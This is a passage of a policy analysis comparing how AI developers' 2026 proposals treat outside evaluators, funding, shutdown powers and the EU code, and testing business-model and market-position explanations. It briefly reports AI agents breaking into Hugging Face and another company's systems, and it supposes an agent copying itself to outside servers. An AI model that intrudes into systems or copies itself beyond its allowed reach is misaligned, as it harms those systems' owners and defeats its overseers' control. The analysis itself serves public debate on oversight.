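Under the market-position explanation, Anthropic would have expected to gain an advantage because evaluators would be harsher on its rivals. But it had said that Mythos was too powerful to release to the public, so it could hardly expect evaluators to find its own models harmless. Outside testing might still have burdened its rivals more if Anthropic was better prepared for it.

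Concern about the risks is the easiest explanation for Anthropic's support of the Massachusetts proposal, which required frequent new work and which Anthropic broke with OpenAI and Google to back. That support is better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, which mostly wrote existing practice into law. But the proposal would not have let Massachusetts stop a release because of the evaluators' findings, so Anthropic was still not accepting the kind of state power that would have burdened it most.

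OpenAI's opposition also doesn't show that it thought the risks were small. It had already proposed mandatory federal testing, and it may sincerely have thought that a national testing centre would do the job better than evaluators working under a Massachusetts law. Its response to a federal bill that required equally frequent evaluations and publication of the results would be a better test of its position.

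Anthropic's later conduct weakens its case somewhat. Its leaked federal draft would probably have overridden the Massachusetts requirement if the requirement had become law. Anthropic promised a revision that would let states set standards for evaluators, but even that might not let Massachusetts require the evaluations Anthropic had praised in the summer.

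## What each company proposed in 2026

In 2026, four companies described how they wanted governments to deal with frontier models. OpenAI published a policy agenda on June 3, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework about a week later. Google released a white paper on June 25, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published his essay "The Future Is for Everyone" on August 10. In September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went beyond Anthropic's framework.

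A company chooses what its own proposal covers, so it can't blame a legislature's drafting for what the proposal leaves out. But asking for a rule commits the company to very little, and the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October was weaker than its June framework. Microsoft and xAI are harder to classify, because Microsoft's main statement is still its 2023 blueprint and Pielemeier and colleagues did not include xAI in their comparison.

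### Who tests a model

Under Anthropic's framework, developers would test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of a law's enactment, they would also have to start engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of danger. The developer could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

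In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI labs. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) wanted the government to have the main role, with Congress requiring the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and build up a group of independent assessors. The centre would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A government tester doesn't need to please the companies it tests, but it depends on the administration in power for its budget and its freedom to report bad news.

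Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body under federal supervision. At first, professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, much as auditors will in Illinois. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the developer could respond to their findings before they finished the report. The report would go to FARO in confidence. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, outsiders might have to test the models directly.

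Google wants to wait because nobody has agreed on those standards yet. Anthropic also conceded that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist, but it wanted evaluators to start anyway and improve with practice. Google's plan also covers fewer dangers. It would identify frontier models by their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not by the risk of losing control of them. Less than three weeks after Google published the paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

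Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are saved copies of an unfinished model. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* explains that officials could then find and fix weaknesses in important systems before the model's public release. This would help defenders, but a finished model may have abilities that its checkpoints lacked. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta set up this check itself and could presumably change it.

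### Who pays the evaluators

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

In June, Anthropic suggested that governments explore paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund. Developers would still bear the cost of a common fund, but none would pay its own evaluator directly. Anthropic's October draft let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

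Google wanted the industry to fund FARO, which could then pay market salaries and attract people who understand the technology. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, and a federal agency would have the final veto. The agency could block a bad rule, but it couldn't make a reluctant board write a strict one. Google also suggested that each developer contract with its auditor, so audits would be funded separately from FARO. This arrangement would leave in place much of the pressure Saurous described.

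OpenAI did not explain in its agenda who would pay the independent assessors. Taxpayers would presumably pay for tests by the federal centre. Meta's Zuckerberg proposed no outside evaluators.

### Who may stop a model

Anthropic listed several ways to block a dangerous model and left the choice to policymakers. In one version, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or denied an evaluator enough time and access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

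Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency. One would allow it to respond only to the listed violations, not to act on its own assessment of the risk. The government's power would then depend heavily on what evaluators wrote. If a lenient evaluator completed its work properly and found no significant risk, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, even if its own scientists were alarmed. How evaluators are chosen and paid is therefore much more important under Anthropic's plan than it first appears.

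Under OpenAI's proposal, federal testers could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats this as a sharp difference from Anthropic's framework.

Google's position is less clear. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied suitable standards. Google wrote of verifying safety practices before launch, which might imply that FARO could hold back a model whose developer failed the check, but it never said so. One precedent it cited, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can bar a broker from the securities business, but Google did not say whether FARO could do anything similar to a developer. Even the audits may be optional, since Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called them "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic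 approach to AI governance*.

Zuckerberg rejected any review before release. He thought the greatest danger was one entity gaining too much control over AI, and a government that could stop any model would have a lot of control. This is a serious argument against giving officials wide discretion, but a weaker one against a narrow power over models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It is especially weak if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the last chance to stop such a model comes before release. Meta announced two open-weight releases alongside his essay, so pre-release review would have interfered with its plans.

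The essay also appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). OpenAI responded to a similar incident by asking for more regulation.

### OpenAI's September call

OpenAI made its most prominent request on September 9, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley opened an investigation the same week. The Federal Trade Commission was already looking into OpenAI and other labs, although an official confirmed this only at the end of the month.

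Lehane's request repeated a call for compulsory federal testing that OpenAI had made in June, before the intrusion. In September the company added support for a duty to notify organisations whose systems its models had breached. It also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, even if capabilities advanced more slowly as a result. Lehane did not say who would enforce such a limit.

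He also endorsed four California bills. Two were about independent assessors and AI auditors, one would protect children who use companion chatbots, and one would require companies that make DNA to follow federal screening standards. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor. Lehane admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

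He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but OpenAI praised the law only after Newsom signed it. Anthropic also lists SB 53 among the laws it advocated.

OpenAI asked for rules on roughly the problem its agents had exposed, so it may have been alarmed by what its agents had done. The sequence of events is equally consistent with an attempt to limit the damage. Asking for regulation helps a company look responsible while senators are investigating it, and a national rule would bind rivals that hadn't suffered the same embarrassment. Lehane also gave a commercial reason, that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

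The call makes OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 harder to explain as a matter of principle. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI's 2026 proposals included audits and incident reports, both of which were in that bill. It offers the sympathetic explanation that OpenAI mainly objected to a state making the rules. But by September, Lehane wanted states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. Congress had been just as inactive in 2024, so either OpenAI had changed its mind about the states or their role had never been its main objection.

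### What Anthropic and OpenAI told California

On September 18, Newsom asked state agencies for advice on strengthening SB 53. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked them to consider placing independent verifiers inside laboratories, having outsiders verify developers' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making developers report more losses of control. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar shutdown requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to growing public alarm.

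Anthropic replied on October 15. It wanted the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. It also made its June idea about funding firmer, proposing that the state run a common fund for evaluators. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* describes this submission and OpenAI's.

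One day after Anthropic sent the letter, Politico published the company's draft federal bill, which would have taken away the power that Anthropic was asking California to create. Anthropic could answer that it wanted states to act only until Congress did, but that would not explain why the draft set a higher threshold for stopping a model.

On October 20, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. Depending on the system, a developer might stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or the internet, or suspend a service. Cloud providers and companies that deploy models would share the duty according to what each controlled. OpenAI noted that a developer can't always shut down copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

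According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, Anthropic opposed mandatory switches for shutting down entire models and preferred to disable a misbehaving agent or cut off a particular customer. The Russian article, however, includes the whole model among the levels at which Anthropic's "circuit breakers" could work. The two companies may therefore have disagreed less about how to engineer a shutdown than about who should decide to use one.

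If an agent started copying itself to outside servers on a Saturday night, a developer under OpenAI's proposal would have the means and the legal duty to isolate it, and could do so within minutes. An attorney general who first had to persuade a judge would take much longer. But if an evaluator found that a model could help make a biological weapon and the developer disputed the finding, a shutdown mechanism would not help if the developer refused to use it. OpenAI's proposal would let the state accuse the developer of breaking the law, while Anthropic's would give the state a direct way to get the model suspended.

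OpenAI also wanted to keep yearly compliance audits separate from technical assessments of whether a model is safe. It suggested assessments when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. This went further than its position in Massachusetts, where it had objected to evaluations every 120 days. But a fixed schedule has the advantage that outsiders can examine a model without anyone first having to acknowledge a serious risk.

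Both companies supported wider incident reporting. This was a change for Anthropic, which in June had proposed counting a loss of control as an incident only if someone was hurt or killed, as SB 53 does.

### What the state recommended

The agencies' report, released on November 18, went further than either company had asked. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would set baseline safety standards and independent organisations would verify compliance throughout a model's development and use. As OpenAI had proposed, developers would have to show that they could shut down their models. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

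Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Anthropic wanted the state to go to court first. An immediate order could keep a dangerous model from running during days or weeks of litigation, but a mistaken order would do more harm. The state's proposal was similar to an option Anthropic had mentioned in June, temporary emergency measures that courts would review afterwards.

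The report left open who would choose and pay the verifiers. Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thought it encouraging that the experts had left this to the legislature. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts wanted the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. But they also recommended a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which suggests that they expected developers to keep paying.

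Other recommendations would affect the companies' research more directly. The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate their work. They would also have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of the recommendations are binding. The legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. The companies wrote their letters before the report came out, so they don't show whether either company would accept an immediate shutdown order.

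### The White House accord and the duties each company accepts

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026). Meta's Zuckerberg had not mentioned outside audits in his essay seven weeks earlier, while Anthropic's Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Both companies could sign because the accord was not legally enforceable. Signing therefore shows that a company was willing to be associated with audits, but it is almost no evidence of whether the company would accept a law requiring them.

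The table covers legal duties only. "Silent" means that the company has no known public position from 2026.

| Company | Public disclosure | Compliance audits | Outside evaluation of models | Government power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts, with risk reports every six months | Accepts; backed them in Illinois and Massachusetts | Accepts, with published reviews | Accepts, through a court |
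| OpenAI | Accepts | Accepts, once a year | Accepts federal testing, and assessments when serious risks arise; objected to a fixed 120-day schedule | Silent; would require developers to use their own shutdown mechanisms |
| Google | Accepts safety frameworks; would keep audit reports confidential | Proposes yearly audits, but has called them voluntary | Possibly later, once standards exist; sided with OpenAI on Massachusetts | Unclear; proposes that developers attest to their own compliance |
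| Meta | Silent | Silent | Offers the government unfinished models; proposes no independent evaluators | Rejects review before release |
| Microsoft | Silent; accepted in its 2023 blueprint | Silent | Silent; accepted in 2023 | Silent; accepted licensing in 2023 |
| xAI | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

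## Does the business model explain the pattern?

According to the business-model explanation, the companies disagree about frontier rules because the same rule costs them very different amounts. Anthropic accepts the most legal duties of the six companies, and it has the simplest business, selling access to closed models. Meta rejects any government review before release. It earns its money from advertising and spent years publishing the weights of its best models.

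Open weights are the clearest example. Anthropic can switch Claude off for every customer, while Meta couldn't recall a Llama model that people had already downloaded, so a duty to shut models down or control their later use was much harder for Meta to meet.

A developer with more users can expect more lawsuits. If, for illustration, one chatbot user in ten million suffered a serious injury each year and sued the developer, a company with 10 million users would face one suit a year and a company with a billion would face 100. Companies with a broad product range also have more legal work. Google and Microsoft have to work out how each new rule applies to search, office software and cloud computing, while Anthropic has little beyond Claude to check.

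Selling to businesses may make regulation more attractive to an AI developer. A bank that lets a model handle customers' accounts has to satisfy its own regulators, so it may prefer a supplier whose safety work an outsider has checked. A developer that sells to banks could then recover some of the cost of regulation through higher sales. Advertisers buying space on Instagram have much less reason to care whether an outsider has checked Meta's safety work.

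### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of this explanation than the American bills, because in July 2025 every company had to decide about the same text. With the American bills, companies responded to different drafts at different times, and some never responded. The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

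Signing the EU code of practice had commercial value, so a signature isn't much evidence that a company fears catastrophe. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

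Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the EU's AI Code of Practice created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In February, while experts were still drafting the code, he had complained more specifically that it put needless obstacles in the way of Western open-source models (Stieffatre, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, 2025).

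The final text partly supports him. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if they find its risks unacceptable. The model's safeguards must also withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Both duties are much harder to meet once the weights are public.

But the drafters also made allowances for open models. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. Free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the code's documentation duty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

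The documentation exemption helped the makers of small open models more than it helped Meta. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models were far smaller, so those companies probably had little reason to worry about recalling them. Mistral is harder to explain, because it built its reputation on open weights and signed anyway. But it sells models to European businesses, which gave it a reason to sign that Meta largely lacked.

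xAI said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright terms an overreach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. If xAI had only wanted to avoid work, this would have been an odd choice, because the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. It requires a detailed report to EU officials before a model's release and, with some exceptions, tests by independent evaluators. xAI seems to have cared more about its training data, and it sued California over a law on disclosing such data that December.

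Google shared some of xAI's worries. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI. It still signed, hoping the code would help Europeans get good AI tools promptly. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive (2025) that it wanted to "further build trust in Microsoft AI models", which is close to saying that customers value a sign of compliance.

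OpenAI was even more open about its commercial interest. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, described EU countries as among the company's top markets and promoted data centres and government partnerships there. OpenAI also said the code reflected safety practices it already had. Anthropic gave a similar reason, saying the code's safety frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and stressed that companies need to be open about risk.

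The large sellers of AI to businesses signed the whole code, while Meta, which had mostly given its models away, refused. This supports the business-model explanation, but only one of the six companies refused outright, so anything else peculiar to Meta would explain the refusal just as well. For example, Zuckerberg seems less worried about catastrophe than Amodei or Musk.

### Meta after Llama

Comparing Meta before and after it changed its flagship model is a cleaner test. In April 2026 Meta replaced its open-weight flagship, Llama, with a proprietary model, Muse Spark. Meta could now switch off its best model as easily as Anthropic could switch off its own. If Meta had opposed frontier rules mainly because its flagship was open-weight, its opposition should have eased.

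Meta's position softened a little. In June the US government was reportedly pressing Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Meta was the only large developer without a voluntary agreement to do so, and it told Reuters that it would sign one soon (Sabah, *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, in Turkish). In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked the federal government to work with companies on testing new models (Reporter.gr, *Ζούκερμπεργκ*, in Greek).

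But signing a voluntary agreement under pressure is very different from accepting a frontier rule. In the same essay, Zuckerberg rejected review before release because he thought delays could make the United States lose its lead. Adam Billen of Encode replied that Zuckerberg had been saying the same thing for 20 years, according to another Greek article, Reporter.gr's *Το μανιφέστο του Μαρκ Ζάκερμπεργκ υπόσχεται να «σώσει» την Αμερική*. In 2019, for instance, Zuckerberg argued that the United States should avoid restricting online speech to set an example for countries such as China. If Billen is right, Zuckerberg's dislike of regulation is older than Llama and doesn't depend on whether Meta's best model is open.

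In September, after Amodei called for slower development, Zuckerberg said that each company was responsible for making its technology safe (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). He argued that companies already had strong commercial and legal incentives to do so, including heavy legal liability if their models caused harm (Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026)). He gave Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent as an example of a company acting without being told to (Insider.gr's *Τι λέει ο Ζούκερμπεργκ για την επιβράδυνση του ρυθμού ανάπτυξης της AI*).

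This argument is hard to reconcile with Meta's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which treated liability as an unfair burden. The two positions are compatible if Zuckerberg meant only ordinary lawsuits over harm that a developer could have avoided. But those suits do little to deter developers of open-weight models, because a victim would struggle to prove that the original developer was to blame for harm caused by a copy that someone else had altered.

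A defender of the business-model explanation could reply that Meta hadn't given up open weights. The company announced an open-weight version of Muse Spark alongside the August essay, so a duty to recall dangerous models would still have caused it trouble. Five months is also a short time for a large company to change its politics.

That reply is fair, but OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models, and in October 2026 it proposed a legal duty to build and use shutdown mechanisms, while noting that a developer can't always reach copies on other people's machines. Evidently, a company with a few open models could ask for a rule that exempts them. Zuckerberg could have proposed such a rule for Muse Spark, but he didn't.

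Meta changed its arguments more than its conclusion. In 2024 and early 2025, its executives complained about the burden on open models. By the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg was talking mainly about America's lead and the danger of concentrated power, but he still opposed letting the government review models before release. The business-model explanation predicted that Meta's position would soften more than it did.

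### OpenAI and Anthropic

Open weights can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree, since both mainly sell access to closed models. OpenAI's consumer business is a more promising explanation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits followed in November, several also over suicides. Anthropic has a much smaller consumer audience, so it is less exposed to such claims.

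Facing such suits could help explain why OpenAI testified for Illinois's SB 3444, but the bill's liability shield covered only catastrophes and would not have stopped a suit like the Raines'. If consumer lawsuits had been OpenAI's main concern, protection against claims by individual users would have been far more valuable.

AnIntent, a blog, suggests a broader commercial motive: audits are only a cost, while liability is "existential". Liability for a catastrophe could plausibly be that large, and having more users does raise the chance that one of them is planning an attack. But a single attack that killed thousands could also bankrupt Anthropic, which has no other large business to fall back on, and Anthropic still opposed the shield. Fear of ruin gives both companies a reason to want protection, so it can't explain why only one of them supported the bill.

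OpenAI has also accepted some rules aimed at its consumer products, such as the California bill on companion chatbots that it endorsed in September 2026. The endorsement came late, but a company concerned mainly with consumer liability could have taken no position.

The lawsuits explain even less of the dispute over how often outsiders should evaluate models. Under the Massachusetts proposal, evaluators would look for catastrophic risks, not for chatbots that encourage suicide, so their findings would rarely help a family suing over ChatGPT. OpenAI might more plausibly worry about delayed releases, but Anthropic has at least as much to fear from a delay.

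Anthropic's support makes more commercial sense if business customers reward outside checks. If they do, OpenAI should have moved closer to Anthropic's position as its own business sales grew. By August 2026 OpenAI was getting more of its revenue from businesses than from consumers, yet that month it objected to the Massachusetts evaluations. Lobbying positions may lag behind revenue, and in October OpenAI did accept technical assessments when serious risks arose. But business customers could also abandon a developer after a damaging public finding. Someone who knew only the revenue figures couldn't have predicted whether either company would support the evaluations.

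### Where the explanation works

The table applies the business-model explanation to the main cases. "After the fact" means the explanation could have accounted for the opposite decision almost as easily.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support for laws against deepfakes | Covered | Most of these laws cost developers little |
| xAI's lawsuits against three states | Covered | Each law threatened a product or its training data |
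| Meta's objections to SB 1047 | Covered | Duties over altered copies were hardest on open-weight developers |
| Responses to the EU code | Mostly covered | The large sellers of AI to businesses signed; Meta refused |
| Meta's position after Muse Spark | Mostly missed | A closed flagship brought little softening |
| Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 | Missed | The bill would have burdened xAI |
| Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal | Partly missed | Its data-centre licences would have cost Microsoft money |
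| OpenAI's support for the liability shield | After the fact | Anthropic had a similar commercial reason to want it |
| The Massachusetts evaluations | After the fact | Business customers could reward outside checks or punish bad findings |

The business-model explanation is most reliable when a rule directly affects something a company sells or wants to keep secret. It predicts well which clause a company will attack, but it is much worse at predicting whether the company wants binding frontier rules at all. It is also too flexible, because when its parts conflict it can explain opposite positions. Anthropic's closed models are the easiest to switch off, yet in October it opposed mandatory switches for shutting down whole models, while OpenAI asked for a shutdown duty. The explanation could account for Anthropic's opposition, since a shutdown would stop nearly all its revenue, but it could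 have accounted for acceptance equally well, since closed models make the switches easy to implement.

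## Does market position explain the pattern?

A rule that costs a company money can still be profitable if it costs competitors more. The market-position explanation depends on this possibility. Since 2025, critics of Anthropic have used this explanation to argue that the company warns about AI to shut out competitors.

### How a rule can protect a large company

Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs. It works because many compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety framework takes about as many lawyers and engineers whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $10 million a year for a company with $600 million in revenue and for another with $60 billion:

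$10 million ÷ $600 million = 1.7%

$10 million ÷ $60 billion = 0.017%

The burden is 100 times as heavy for the smaller company. If both companies keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the rule costs the smaller one a sixth of its profit and the larger one about 0.2%.

The larger company still has to recover its own $10 million. If it makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales, equal to about 4% of the smaller company's revenue. But customers who leave the smaller company may go to other competitors. If three large companies split those customers equally, the smaller one has to lose $75 million in sales, an eighth of its revenue, before any of the three breaks even. The tactic therefore suits a dominant company better than one of several leaders.

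Regulatory capture, in which regulators serve an industry instead of the public, is a broader idea. Captured regulators may write strict rules that keep newcomers out, or weak ones that restrict no one. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, examines the danger of weak rules and the use of "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites the paper.

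Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Lawmakers who realise they don't understand the technology ask experts, many of whom work for the companies the law would bind. Anthropic has this kind of influence. Its requests helped shape the amendments to Illinois's SB 315, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

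### Sacks's charge and the replies

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering on October 14, 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". This was an exaggeration, because the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills that year, far more than one company could have inspired.

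Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Agreement with the administration in many areas doesn't rebut the charge, because a company could still want to burden its rivals.

Dario Amodei gave a more relevant reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". His point about customers is only partly convincing, because a start-up that builds an app on Claude brings Anthropic money, but one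 that trains its own frontier model competes with it.

Amodei had also given a more self-interested reason for treating small companies gently. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors, or "even just be accused" of it. He evidently wanted to avoid the accusation, but Anthropic was accused anyway.

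Neither side's allies were neutral. Sacks is a venture capitalist and a former official. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covers Hoffman's defence of the company. Hoffman belongs to a firm that has invested in Anthropic.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had claimed on Sacks's podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. This claim is second-hand and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense", so it deserves little weight. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval.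 If he is right, Anthropic's best models would have to wait too.

### The $500 million threshold

The main duties in SB 53 and SB 315 apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A training run of that size might cost about $139 million at the prices assumed earlier for xAI's Memphis cluster. A start-up that can raise that much can probably also afford to describe its safety tests, and it doesn't have to publish a framework until its revenue passes $500 million.

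Start-up groups have nevertheless opposed these laws. In Illinois they complained about the cost of audits that SB 315 requires only of large developers.

Shaw Local reports two better arguments from Jeremy Kudon, who leads the coalition that opposed the Illinois audits. One is that small companies adapting someone else's open model might meet the definition of a frontier developer. The concern is fair because SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. Still, a small company covered this way in California would only have to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents.

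Kudon also said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. Anthropic's history supports this. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, according to Amodei. A young company growing that fast could cross the threshold before it had hired a compliance team, though it would have the money to hire one.

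The threshold therefore refutes the claim that Anthropic backed these laws to burden start-ups directly, because a company with that aim would have had no reason to propose exempting them.

### Indirect burdens on smaller rivals

The fixed costs would be hardest on a developer just above the threshold. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are far above it, and xAI's revenue counts together with SpaceX's. The companies most likely to be hurt are future entrants that grow past $500 million in revenue while still losing money. They could one day threaten Anthropic's profits, but it would be odd to plan a political campaign around companies that barely exist.

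A future legislature could also lower the threshold. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update SB 53, and they might use that power to extend the law to smaller developers. They might equally raise the threshold as the industry grows. Anthropic's support for updates therefore doesn't show that it intended the law to cover smaller developers.

Customers could extend the rules to developers that the law exempts. Suppose a bank receives a published audit from each large developer and then asks every supplier for one. An exempt start-up would have to buy an audit or lose the sale. Large buyers are important to Anthropic, since nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. This burden is plausible, but there is no evidence here that it has driven small developers out of the market.

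The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture also plan to invest at least $1 billion each over five years to expand the supply of outside assessments. A rival might reasonably distrust an evaluator that Anthropic had helped to finance. But more evaluators should make assessments cheaper for everyone, which would lower rivals' costs rather than raise them.

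Critics have a stronger commercial argument about open-weight models, which compete with Claude and may be cheaper. The opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) accused Anthropic of casting suspicion on these models to protect its closed ones. Rules on controlling a model after release do burden open-weight developers most. But Amodei told his critics in August that he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and in October Anthropic opposed mandatory switches for shutting down whole models. A company trying to outlaw open weights would have welcomed that requirement, because developers can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

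### Did Anthropic's position change as it grew?

As Anthropic's revenue rises, the fixed cost of complying with rules becomes less of a burden, and a barrier against smaller companies becomes more useful. If market position determines its stance, Anthropic should have become more supportive of strict rules as it overtook its rivals.

The table uses the invented $10 million compliance cost. Its last revenue figure is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

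| Date | Anthropic's position | Annualised revenue around then | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cautiously favourable to the amended SB 1047 | About $1 billion by January 2025 | About 1% |
| September 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 | About $7 billion in October | 0.14% |
| May 2026 | Supported yearly audits in Illinois | $47 billion | 0.02% |
| Summer 2026 | Supported evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts | A reported $65 billion | 0.015% |
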